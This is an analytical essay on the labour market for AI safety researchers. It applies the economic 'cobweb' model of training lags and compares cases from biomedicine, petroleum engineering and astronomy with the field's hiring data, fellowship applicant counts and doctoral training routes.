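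The result on funding is more persuasive because it barely changes from one version of the model to another. For each extra student whom the NIH supported through a traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship, about one extra student enrolled that year. This funding helps explain why students kept enrolling when their job prospects were poor, a puzzle that the economist Paula Stephan had raised. It can also lead to too many graduates even when students forecast pay correctly, since a student may enrol mainly because the place comes with a salary.

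Some of the extra students did not finish. A 1% rise in the share of students with NIH support at entry was associated with a fall of nearly 2% in doctorates six years later, relative to the number who had enrolled. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that programmes may have admitted weaker candidates, or that students left when they saw the market deteriorate. The estimate uses only five years of data, so its size is unreliable, but such departures would make the later surplus smaller than enrolment figures imply.

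### Petroleum engineering

Petroleum engineers find oil and gas and design the wells that extract them, and a bachelor's degree is enough to enter the profession. Their job market has had two booms, the first in the 1970s, when the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and a search for oil elsewhere led employers to hire rapidly. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Students Lose Enthusiasm for Petroleum Degrees*, enrolment reached 11,014 in 1983, then oil prices slumped and enrolment fell to 1,387 by 1990. It stayed below 2,000 until 2005.

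Han and Winters (2019), in *Industry Fluctuations and College Major Choices*, studied that first cycle and found that the boom drew students into petroleum engineering and geology and the bust drove them away. The effects were especially strong among people born in states with large energy industries. They see this as a sign that moving is costly and that information spreads imperfectly. A student in Texas would probably hear about layoffs before a student in Vermont, so the delay may differ between people choosing the same degree in the same year.

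The first bust helped cause the second boom. Companies had hired so little since the 1980s that most of their engineers were close in age and began to near retirement together. From about 2002, job openings exceeded the number of new graduates, although the profession was not growing. Oil prices then spiked in 2008, which made it profitable to drill in shale and other difficult places. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018) report in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* that average starting pay, in 2014 dollars, jumped from $73,711 in 2008 to $91,275 in 2009 and peaked at $99,111 in 2013. Universities awarded 252 petroleum engineering degrees in 2003, 521 in 2008, 1,030 in 2011 and 1,383 in 2015.

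For a decade, students who followed current pay chose well. In 2012, 97% of new graduates found jobs in the oil and gas industry. Lynn and colleagues take this case as evidence that American students and universities supply engineers when employers pay for them, without special programmes to correct a shortage. They see no sign that universities lowered their standards. American students contributed more to the early growth than foreign students did.

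In 2013 Daniel Hill, head of petroleum engineering at Texas A&M University, and his predecessor Stephen Holditch published an editorial warning about the boom and comparing it with the early 1980s. First-year enrolment across the country had risen 55% in one year, from 1,388 to 2,153. All their own graduates were still getting offers, but they feared that jobs would not grow as quickly as classes, and they urged universities to control what they called "unbounded growth". Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin did limit their numbers, but other departments kept expanding and overtook them, so the limits moved students elsewhere without stopping the boom.

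Petroleum engineering students have tended to take about two years to react to a fall in oil prices, according to The Maritime Executive. Oil fell from around $100 a barrel in 2014 to about $45 in the autumn of 2015, and two thirds of the 2015 graduates found work in the industry, compared with 95% a year earlier. Enrolment had reached a record 11,332 in 2014. It fell by 1% the following year, its first fall in 13 years, and a further drop of 7% was expected. Pennsylvania State University's enrolment had already dropped from 860 to 782, but it was about to graduate its largest petroleum engineering class. Mississippi State University had reopened a programme it suspended in 1995, and enrolled 67 students in autumn 2015 after expecting 25.

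The enrolment boom looks like a cobweb, since students rushed to enrol when the job market was good and the largest classes graduated after it had turned bad. But the fall in oil prices, which students did not cause, ended the hiring. Starting pay had stopped rising in 2013 and employment had slipped between 2012 and 2014, so the larger classes may already have begun to weaken the market. The collapse came too soon afterwards to show how much a glut of graduates would have hurt the market by itself.

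### Telling a cobweb from repeated shocks

Several familiar patterns can occur whether students follow today's job market or anticipate tomorrow's. One is a shortage after a jump in demand, which *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2018) traces through the research on scientists and engineers. Another is a slump in graduations after a boom. Majumdar and Shimmotsu's simulation produced a long slump even though its students forecast correctly.

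Timing is more informative. In the simple cobweb, a four-year degree produces peaks eight years apart even if demand is steady. When workers stay for decades, the cycle is slower. Students who enrolled during a shortage keep graduating for four years after it ends, so the surplus grows for four years before it starts to shrink. This is a quarter of the cycle, so a repeating cycle lasts about 16 years. Engineering enrolment peaked in 1957, 1965 and 1982, at intervals of 8 and 17 years. These intervals fit the two versions of the cobweb about equally well, but a series of unrelated shocks could easily have produced the same dates.

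Petroleum engineering's peaks, in 1983 and 2014, were 31 years apart, which is far too long for a cycle caused by the time it takes to earn a four-year degree. The retirement of people hired in the first boom, about a career later, explains part of the gap, and the price of oil explains the rest.

A better test is to look for reversals while demand was steady or rising. Engineering offers a good candidate: first-year enrolment fell by 18% between 1957 and 1962, even though R&D spending was climbing rapidly and the government founded NASA in 1958. The large classes that had enrolled in the mid-1950s were graduating in those years, and engineers' pay stopped gaining on other occupations in the early 1960s. A cobweb would produce this pattern. The later turns can be explained without one, because enrolment fell from the mid-1960s to 1973 as the government cut back R&D, then soared as R&D recovered,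 with much of the later spending going to defence. The biomedical surplus likewise followed a decision by Congress to stop raising a budget.

A cycle can keep going only if students respond strongly enough to pay. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate that 10% more biomedical scientists lower relative pay by about 7.5%. In their data, universities awarded about 8,300 doctorates a year, and the workforce was about 280,000. If pay rose by 1% and enrolment by 3.4% for six years, and every extra student finished, the workforce would be about 0.6% larger and pay about 0.45% lower. In the notation of the previous section, r would be about 0.45, and the swings would die out quickly. But that workforce includes technicians and others without doctorates. If new doctorates compete with only half of it, r is about 0.9 and the swings could last for generations of students. The calculation doesn't settle whether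 a cycle would last, but it shows why pay in a large profession reacts slowly to enrolment.

The clearest difference between the theories is that a large number of people already in training deters only forward-looking students. A researcher could therefore compare years with similar current pay and expected demand but different numbers in training. Syverson's equations come close to this test. In them, high engineering enrolment one year earlier goes with higher enrolment now, while high enrolment two years earlier goes with lower enrolment now. The negative relationship could mean that new students notice how many others are ahead of them, or only that unusually large jumps tend to reverse a little.

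In petroleum engineering, the number of students already in training did not visibly deter new ones. First-year enrolment jumped by 55% in 2012, when more people were already in training than at any time since the 1980s. This does not prove that the new students were naive, since they may have expected demand to grow just as quickly, as many employers did. But it suggests that publishing the number of students would not have been enough to stop them, particularly as two senior professors made that number public the following year and enrolment kept rising.

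There is evidence that students respond strongly to current pay and jobs in nearly every field that economists have examined. There is also evidence of partial foresight among students taking bachelor's degrees in engineering and among future secondary school teachers. For doctorates, the only direct test here favours naive expectations, but it is too short to rule out foresight. Nobody has shown convincingly that a profession's entrants kept a cycle going by themselves, though the engineers of 1957 to 1962 are the closest case. The busts with the clearest causes began when government decisions or changes in a commodity market reduced demand, and students already in training kept graduating for several more years.

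## What plays the part of wages and training time in AI safety?

In the textbook model, a surplus of workers lowers pay, and lower pay discourages the next class of students from entering the field. In much of science, a surplus has little effect on pay, because a grant or university budget funds a set number of posts at a roughly fixed salary. A laboratory with money for two postdoctoral researchers hires two, whether five people apply or fifty, and the other applicants queue. AI safety nonprofits, government institutes and university groups also hire from fixed budgets, so research on queues in science is probably a better guide to them than research on engineers' wages.

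### Posts that depend on budgets

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow the staff of American biomedical laboratories. It covered only renewals of the NIH's main research grant, which lasts four or five years. For more than a fifth of these, the new money arrived over 30 days late. In laboratories that relied on a single grant, such a gap made staff about 40% more likely to have no job in the United States, and roughly half of those people seem to have left the country. The job losses were among graduate students and postdocs, while professors kept their posts. Laboratories with several grants showed no effect.

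People who went on working in the United States after a gap in funding earned 20% less than those whose funding had continued. A student would not have noticed this fall in pay, because advertised postdoc salaries presumably stayed the same.

*A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* shows how a fixed number of posts produces a queue. In the model, 3% of professors leave each year and departments replace them. When candidates outnumber openings, those not hired stay in postdocs or leave academia, as a quarter of postdocs do each year.

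The model assumes that 45% of people who finish graduate study take a postdoc and 8% compete for a faculty post at once. With 4,000 professors, there are 120 openings a year, and about 9% of postdocs compete for them in any one year. The numbers of graduates below are invented, and the other figures follow from the model's settings once the numbers have settled:

| Graduates a year | Professors | Postdocs | Candidates per opening |
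|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4,000 | about 1,140 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | about 1,500 | 1.8 |
| 1,500 | 4,000 | about 2,400 | 2.8 |

In the model, if 1,000 people graduate each year, 450 start postdocs and only about 75 of those ever become professors. Training 50% more graduates increases the number of postdocs by 60% but doesn't increase the number of professors. Training 20% fewer shortens the queue for professorships but doesn't end it. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the real profession, because the strength of competition in the model is an assumption.

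In the model, nobody changes subject in response to the queue. The number of graduates comes from degree records, so the queue can grow or shrink but can't start a cycle.

### Astronomers and their adverts

Records from astronomy show a queue for jobs forming over many years. Metcalfe (2007), in *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers*, compared the number of new American doctorates with the jobs in the American Astronomical Society's register. Between 1982 and 1992, federal funding for astronomy research grew by more than 80%, mainly because NASA was preparing the Hubble Space Telescope. Over the same period the number of doctorates more than doubled, from 121 to 254, and it reached 321 in 1995. The total number of jobs advertised hardly changed until the mid-1990s. In 1995 the register advertised 54 tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, so there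 were nearly six new doctorates for each one.

An extra $100 million of research funding was associated with 40 to 50 more doctorates four years later, although delays of up to five years fitted the data about equally well. As with the NIH's budget, the money paid for training but not for careers afterwards.

Some undergraduate programmes began to warn students by comparing their chances of a long career in astronomy with their chances of becoming professional athletes. The number of doctorates then fell from 320 in 1997 to 251 in 2002. This could be a cobweb cycle driven by a queue for jobs, with students staying away because jobs were scarce even though pay had not dropped. But funding had also levelled off in the 1990s, and that alone could explain the fall.

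By 2006 the market had improved. There was more than one postdoc advert for each new doctorate, and about one faculty advert for every two. Metcalfe calculated that a new astronomer might hold two or three jobs before finding a stable one. But expectations had not adjusted, as 87% of first-year students in astronomy departments wanted an academic post and fewer than half could expect to get one. Adverts are an imperfect measure of openings, because a professor who moves between universities creates an advert without creating a post.

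The improvement did not last. *Astronomy Job Crisis* (2015) reported that American universities were awarding about 150 astronomy doctorates a year, up by half in a decade, while employers advertised 60 to 75 permanent posts a year. Metcalfe's count of doctorates also included theses from other departments, so the two ratios of doctorates to posts are not comparable. Some junior faculty posts drew 200 or more applicants, but that figure overstates the number of job seekers per post, since one person may apply for every suitable post in a year.

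In 1991 Harley Thronson predicted that retirements would open up posts for a while, after which the newly hired professors would train students and restore the surplus. A similar process could operate in AI safety, where people already in jobs act as mentors. MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London, planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026* page. If employers hire more researchers, more people can mentor, and training places may then grow faster than posts.

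Queues can also last for years. *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026) reports that theorists who obtained faculty posts did so five to six years after their doctorates on average. Openings also changed sharply while people waited. The number of adverts fell by about 26% in the 2020–21 hiring season, probably because of the pandemic.

### What entrants can see

A student choosing AI safety cannot see the queue directly. What they can see is pay, statements by employers, lists of vacancies, rankings of the world's problems and the acceptance rates of training programmes. Most of these would hardly change if too many people trained:

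| Signal | What determines it | Likely effect of a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at AI companies | Demand for AI skills across the economy | Small |
| Fellowship stipends | The programme's budget | Small |
| Statements that AI safety is "talent-constrained" | Employers' difficulty in finding particular skills | Small if the queue lacks those skills |
| Rankings of problems | How serious and neglected a problem seems | None directly |
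| Vacancy lists | Budgets and staff turnover | Posts fill faster, but employers may advertise just as many |
| Acceptance rates | Applicants for each place | They fall |

Pay is the closest match to wages in the textbook cobweb model, but safety researchers can also do other AI work. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) reviews evidence that employers pay more for AI skills than for other skills, even within the same firm and job title. Safety researchers could leave if their pay fell far below what other AI jobs offer, so employers who want to keep them have to follow the wider market. Pay for safety researchers could therefore stay high, or rise, while many newly trained people have no job in the field.

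Fellowship stipends have risen, although the textbook predicts they would fall. MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, and MATS (2026) raised this to $6,400 for the following winter, an increase of 28%. Far more people apply to such programmes than can get in, so a programme that only wanted to fill its places could have paid less. A higher stipend may attract stronger applicants, but it also makes the field look short of people.

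Employers and training programmes often say that AI safety is short of talent. In a January call for applications, MATS (2026) described reducing risks from AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for AI safety work, and investigates whether IT consulting firms could supply trained engineers and researchers. These statements can be true even when there are many applicants. Adam Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, an essay online by May 2024, identifies a shortage of research leads, meaning people who generate research ideas, choose between them and decide how to respond to the results. More junior applicants do not relieve that shortage, and may worsen it if they all need supervision. Training programmes also have a reason to stress the shortage, because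 they need applicants and donors.

It can be hard to tell whether an employer lacks people or money. In an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, used METR as an example of where donations could help, saying it had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. METR's founder, however, has said that it could raise the money but not find the people. If she is right, another qualified applicant would be more useful to METR than another donor, but most readers of such claims cannot check them.

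Problem rankings are even less sensitive to a surplus of trained people. Todd thinks misalignment and the loss of control over AI systems are probably the most important and neglected risks. A neglected problem is one that few people work on, so a thousand trained people without jobs in the field would leave it just as neglected.

Vacancy lists change with hiring, but they don't show how many people want the openings. They can also mix jobs with training. Todd recommends 80,000 Hours' job board, which Qureshi notes includes a growing number of fellowships. Someone who judges demand by the length of such a list may be counting training places whose graduates will soon compete for the jobs.

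The remaining substitute for wages is acceptance rates, which fall as soon as more people apply for the same places. They are also an imperfect measure of competition, because an easier application form probably attracts more casual applicants. MATS, for example, shortened its form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish in an hour or two. Still, someone who applies for a fellowship learns within months how strong the competition is, whereas a doctoral student may get into a good programme easily and discover the competition for jobs only at the end.

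### How long each route takes

Training lags in AI safety range from a few months to about seven years. Astronomy is a rough guide to the length of American doctorates, and Metcalfe gives a median there of four years after two years of coursework. British doctorates are shorter, usually three to four years. Students also have to wait for a place. Late in the year, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) warned readers that they would not start until about September 2025, or September 2026 if they missed the deadlines.

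According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the main fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and the autumn cohort's lasts 10 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which usually starts about two weeks after the main programme. In recent cohorts, roughly 80% of applicants got an extension. The autumn cohort starts nearly four months after its application deadline, and the winter cohort starts four and a half months after its deadline.

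Self-study has no fixed length. 80,000 Hours has a guide to getting into AI safety in three months, but this is an adviser's target for motivated people, not a measured average. Todd says people can move into operations, communications or policy jobs in a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

| Route | Length of training | Training lag, including the wait to start |
|---|---|---|
| US doctorate | 5–6 years | 6–7 years |
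| UK doctorate | 3–4 years | 4–5 years |
| MATS fellowship | 10–12 weeks | 6–7 months |
| MATS fellowship with extension | 9–15 months | 12–20 months |
| Self-study | about 3 months, as a target | about 3 months |
| Mid-career move into operations, communications or policy | little or none | a couple of months |

The times that include the wait are estimates based on application dates, and they leave out the months people spend deciding. The table shows when someone could take a first job, which may be far from the job they want. Gleave thinks it typically takes about five years to gain the skills and experience of a research lead. A ten-week fellowship can start that process sooner but cannot replace most of it, so the lag for research leads may be about five years by any route.

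### For and against a doctorate

Gleave argues that a doctorate should be the default for people who want to become research leads, though not for most people in AI safety. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often see immediately whether it is promising, so students who propose an idea every week get feedback far more often than people who work alone. Doctoral students also have three to five years of funding, enough time to try at least two ambitious research agendas. Engineers at AI companies learn faster how to run experiments, but their managers usually choose the questions.

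*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety, gives a much less favourable account. The author argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world, and that academics far from the leading companies often do not know which problems matter most. They also lack the computing power for much research on large models and cannot examine the most advanced ones from the inside. A doctorate commits people for three to seven years, depending on the country, and machine-learning employers do not insist on one. According to the author, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study what happens inside models, have no graduate degrees.

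Gleave and the former student seem to disagree most about feedback. Gleave describes a supervisor who steers students away from dead ends every week, while the former student describes projects that run for months before anyone knows whether they worked. But both accept that mentors vary a great deal and that a good one matters more than the type of institution. Gleave would choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Both also think a doctorate can teach people to judge research ideas. A student would learn more about these points by questioning a supervisor's current students than by settling the general argument.

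The more important disagreement is about time. Gleave concedes that the research-lead path looks unattractive if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, is likely within five years. If it is ten years away, a graduate would have about five years to contribute. By 2026 some forecasts had moved its arrival much earlier, and *Policy career planning*, an essay from that year, questions the assumption that a field will look much the same after a six-year doctorate. Anyone who accepts those forecasts has a reason to avoid long training even if jobs are plentiful.

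The alternatives have also improved. Gleave compared the doctorate mainly with independent research and with jobs carrying out other people's ideas, and said he would welcome better ways to train research leads. A commenter on his essay praised MATS but thought that only universities could train good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Since then MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. Its fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, more than the hour every two weeks that Gleave considers the minimum for most people. With an extension, that support can last more than a year. His argument still partly holds, because MATS gives fellows much less time than a doctorate to try ideas that fail.

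Some people choose a doctorate because they can't find a job. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* describes people finishing programmes such as MATS without firm plans, in a very competitive job market. It recommends a doctorate as a backup. Even the former student thinks a doctorate is reasonable for people whom safety organisations have turned down, partly because some good doctoral programmes are easier to get into.

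Starting a doctorate when jobs are scarce is the reverse of what happens in a cobweb. If enough people do it, enrolment rises in a weak job market, and the extra graduates look for work four to seven years later. Employers might need them by then, or they might join earlier applicants who are still looking. The evidence for this pattern is anecdotal, but the pattern makes doctoral enrolment a poor measure of confidence in the job market.

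### Long routes and short routes

Doctorates take long enough to produce a cobweb cycle. Someone who read about a shortage in autumn 2026, applied and started an American doctorate in September 2027 would look for work in 2032 or 2033. By then four or five more classes would have started, or about two fewer if the doctorate were British. The supply of research leads could follow a similar cycle even without doctorates, since they need several years of experience.

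Fellowships are short, so news of a surplus can reach applicants quickly. A fellow who applied in June 2026 could be looking for work in December, or in late 2027 after a full extension. In the earlier example with 100 vacancies, lags this short produced little or no overshoot. A cobweb among fellows is still possible, but each full cycle would take only about one to three years. Self-study and mid-career moves would take even less time.

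Extensions could hide a surplus for part of that time, as postdocs do in mathematics. MATS (2026) announced that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month, so most of a cohort can continue without finding a job. MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. This is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported and covers people who entered when the field was smaller, so it may not predict how the 2026 cohorts will do.

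A short lag prevents overshoot only if people stop entering when posts run out, and many of the signals in AI safety would not lead them to stop. Suppose a field adds 60 posts a year while fellowships train 100 people, and applicants follow a problem ranking that never changes. The queue grows by 40 people in the first year. If a quarter of those waiting give up each year, as postdocs do in the mathematics model, the queue levels off at 160, or at 560 if fellowships train 200 people a year. These totals are the same whether training lasts ten weeks or five years, but with five-year training the queue takes five years to appear.

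## Has AI safety swung from shortage to surplus?

For most of the past decade, advisers and employers have complained that too few people work on AI safety, and for nearly as long, applicants have complained that they cannot get hired. In a cobweb cycle, these complaints would alternate, separated by the time it takes to train new workers, but in AI safety they have mostly come at the same time.

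### From the talent gap to the fall of FTX

The early calls for people came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the movement's donors still pay for much of the field. From 2015, 80,000 Hours argued that the movement was shorter of skilled people than of money, and called this a talent gap. Readers acted on the advice, and in 2018 hundreds of people applied for a handful of research jobs at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. In early 2019 one applicant published an account of a year spent applying to effective-altruist organisations without success.

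By then 80,000 Hours, which had popularised the idea of a shortage, had already warned readers about the phrase "talent gap". It explained in late 2018 that employers were short of people with particular skills, which more applicants would not necessarily bring. This is how people could describe both a shortage and a crowd of applicants in the same year.

This crowding arose because many people followed advice to apply for a small number of posts. Training had little to do with it, since most of the jobs required no special course and people could apply within months of reading that they were needed. The evidence also covers the whole movement, in which AI safety was one cause among several, and it consists of advice and personal accounts rather than counts of applicants or jobs.

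The next change came from donors. In February 2022 the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and his colleagues launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and listed AI among its priorities. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Both the boom and the bust were demand shocks, so a student who started a doctorate in 2022 because money was plentiful could not have predicted the collapse from the number of other students.

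MATS was short of money by summer 2023 and had to limit its number of fellows. It did not name FTX as the reason, though the timing fits. Some people also wanted the field to grow slowly. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay from inside MATS, describes an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. The essay argues that funders have since held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, while the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Its author, who runs an organisation that depends on such funders, acknowledges the conflict of interest.

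Demand then recovered, again for reasons unrelated to entrants. OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of FTX's collapse, and governments soon began to hire. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, the United States set up a similar body that year, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. By 2025 training programmes and advisers were calling for more people again.

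| Period | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–18 | Advisers report a talent gap and more people apply | Advice to entrants |
| 2018–19 | Hundreds of applicants compete for a few posts | Entrants |
| 2021–22 | New donors promise large sums | Demand shock |
| Late 2022–23 | FTX collapses and promised grants disappear | Demand shock |
| 2023–24 | Governments and new nonprofits start hiring | Demand shock |
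| 2025–26 | Employers call for people while queues lengthen | Both |

In this record, money and politics caused the largest changes in the number of posts, while new entrants increased competition for them in 2018–19 and again in 2025–26.

### How many posts there are

Stephen McAleese has made the most careful public count of the field. In 2022 he estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety (two people working half-time count as one), with about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other work.

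McAleese listed every organisation he knew of and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. He calls these estimates intuitive guesses. He fitted a growth curve to the technical total, which gave 21% a year, and a line to the non-technical total, which gave about 30%. For earlier years, he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, so the model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One commenter who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world were then doing what he would count as research on existential risk from AI. The model has about 50 for that year, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

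The assumption makes the growth rates unreliable, but his list shows where the recent posts came from. Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ about 240 of the technical staff, which accounts for most of the rise from 300 to 600. The British institute alone employs 50 of them. The non-technical rise from 100 to 500 is harder to believe. Organisations that already existed in 2022 employ nearly 300 of the 489 people on his non-technical list, so unless they tripled in size, much of the increase must come from a wider definition.

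Commenters thought that McAleese had missed people. One noticed that each new version raised the figures for earlier years, which suggested that he kept finding researchers he had previously missed. The commenter estimated that the true number of technical researchers might be 50–100% higher than the current count of 600, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but said that the change in his model also explained part of the revision. Another commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. The count also leaves out staff at large companies who spend only part of their time on safety. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety research had grown faster in universities than in new organisations. No count for 2026 seems to have appeared.

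If technical posts grow by 21% a year and other posts by 30%, employers add about 280 posts a year, or about 560 if McAleese missed half of the field. By the estimate quoted earlier, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish programmes in 2026, which is about four to nine for each new post. The real ratio is lower, because people who leave also open posts, some fellows are students who return to university, and one person may complete two or three fellowships. Even if the ratio were half as high, more people would finish fellowships than there would be new posts.

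### How many people apply

MATS publishes more about its applicants than other programmes do. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The programme accepted 33% of applicants that year, which implies about 94 people applied. In summer 2023, 461 people applied and MATS admitted 69, of whom 60 went on to the main research phase with 15 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

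The figure for 2026 is harder to verify. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer cohort and 126 received offers. This page belongs to an unsigned set of analyses from May 2026, which is almost certainly internal work because it uses application records and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would hold. MATS's public site confirms the 120 fellows and 100 mentors but not the number of applicants. There is indirect support for the set in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), which counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025. With 98 fellows, that gives an acceptance rate of 6.7%, and MATS has separately put the rate at about 7%. The counts deserve more trust than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts the tables beside it. For example, the commentary reports a growing share of applicants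 whose highest degree is a bachelor's, while the table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

| Summer cohort | Applicants | Admitted | Share admitted | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 94 | 31 | 33% | 7 |
| 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% | 15 |
| 2025 | 1,454 completed, about 2,300 started | 98 | 6.7% or 4.3% | 57 |
| 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% | 100 |

In 2025, 2,300 people started a MATS application but only 1,454 finished it. MATS shortened the form for 2026, so that year's 2,203 applicants could be compared with either group. If they resemble the people who started in 2025, interest did not grow and the chance of a place rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. If they resemble those who finished, interest grew by half and the chance fell slightly. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, which fits the growth between 2022 and 2025 but is a misleading guide to later growth.

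Over the last five cohorts, completed applications rose from each summer to the next and from one winter to the next. The totals were 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210, with a few duplicates in the last figure. The alternation between high and low numbers could be mistaken for a cobweb cycle, but the high numbers are from summer cohorts, when students are free, and the low ones are from winter cohorts.

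About 26% of MATS's 2026 applicants had applied before, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). This is the clearest sign of a queue, though some of these people may not be qualified. Adding up applicants across rounds therefore counts many people more than once. MATS encourages people to reapply and tells applicants that it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times.

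Many rejected applicants appear to be good. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, wrote when its acceptance rate was about 15% that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could not find better options. In three successive cohorts, a coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows, and everything on the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort (MATS (2026)). Mentors rated only people who had passed the same filter, which weakens any such relation. Still, a programme that chooses 126 people from 2,203 with tools this imprecise must turn away many who would have done as well.

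### What happens to the people who get in

MATS reports encouraging placement rates. In 2025 it said that about 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working in AI safety or security. Its website now gives 75% for those who graduated before 2026. If the older alumni stayed in the field, the 2025 graduates must have done worse, but they have had less time to find work, and some were probably still in funded extensions. MATS does not explain how it calculated either figure.

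*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment in 2024, and that 1.4% had gone to work on making AI more capable. But only 49% were employed or on internships. The other 29% were doing independent research, which usually means living on a grant or savings rather than a salary. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

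Only 72 people answered, or 46% of the alumni at the time. About 56 of them (78%) worked on alignment. If none of the roughly 85 others worked in the field, the true rate was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, so the true rate is probably below 78%.

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 of the roughly 450 people who had passed through the programme responded. MATS (2026) warns that most answers came from engaged and successful alumni and recommends treating the results as an upper bound. The results are also inconsistent, because the table shows at least 83% of respondents in every cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text puts the share at 50–80% or higher. In one cohort, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, which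 is possible only if most of them counted the same job in both columns.

MATS alumni are also a poor guide to everyone else, because the programme selects only a few applicants. The figures do suggest that people with a strong reference and a known name on their CV can usually find something to do in the field. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. If the benefit comes largely from standing out among other applicants, MATS may improve its fellows' chances without raising the number of people the field employs.

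### Six hundred and seventy applications for one post

A set of 25 interviews from 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, including those described earlier who had left well-paid work, and seven people who led organisations or specialised in recruitment. Employers described hundreds of applications for single posts, and one received 670 for a job in special projects, yet posts stayed open for months. The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article on the same subject, so people with complaints about hiring were probably more likely to come forward.

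One explanation for posts staying empty despite many applicants, which some employers gave, is that the applicants have the wrong skills. One employer found that candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" when they tried the work, while someone with a less obvious background did well. Recruiters also described applicants whose CVs matched the advert too perfectly and who could not discuss the experience they had listed. AI tools have made such applications easier to produce, so 670 applications may now include far fewer serious candidates than 670 would have in 2019.

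The kind of work in demand also matters, since new fellows do little to relieve the shortage of research leads that Gleave described. In late 2025, one employer made a similar complaint about whom MATS selects, claiming that half of recent fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS disputes this, saying that its mentors mostly want people who can run experiments well and that fellows' technical ability has risen. Neither side has published data that would settle the matter, but both describe a programme that trains one kind of researcher while some employers look for another.

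A lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation, because one hiring manager reported at least 20 candidates in every round who seemed qualified to advance immediately. Employers' caution seems to be part of it. Seven of the professionals described employers as conservative, and some had heard them say they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two tests that took eight hours in total. Caution can make sense for a team of ten, where one bad hire does a lot of damage, but several interviewees pointed out that it is harder to defend for people who believe they have only a few years to make AI safe.

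Employers also look for signals that outsiders lack. Five interviewees involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the effective-altruist community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Three organisations had trouble judging experience from other fields. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. An experienced civil servant can therefore wait months for a job while an employer honestly reports that it cannot find anyone suitable.

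Mentors are the usual example of a shortage of senior people, but they may now be less scarce. In 2023 MATS called mentors' time its limiting constraint and turned down only about two would-be mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 took part, and for the following winter MATS accepted 27% of applicants. The number of fellows per mentor also fell from about four in 2023 to little more than one in 2026. MATS may be rejecting mentors whose research it thinks is weak. But a programme whose main problem was finding mentors would not turn most of them away, so money or staff may now be the tighter limit. The winter 2027 fellowship costs $43,200 per fellow in stipend and computing, before housing and meals.

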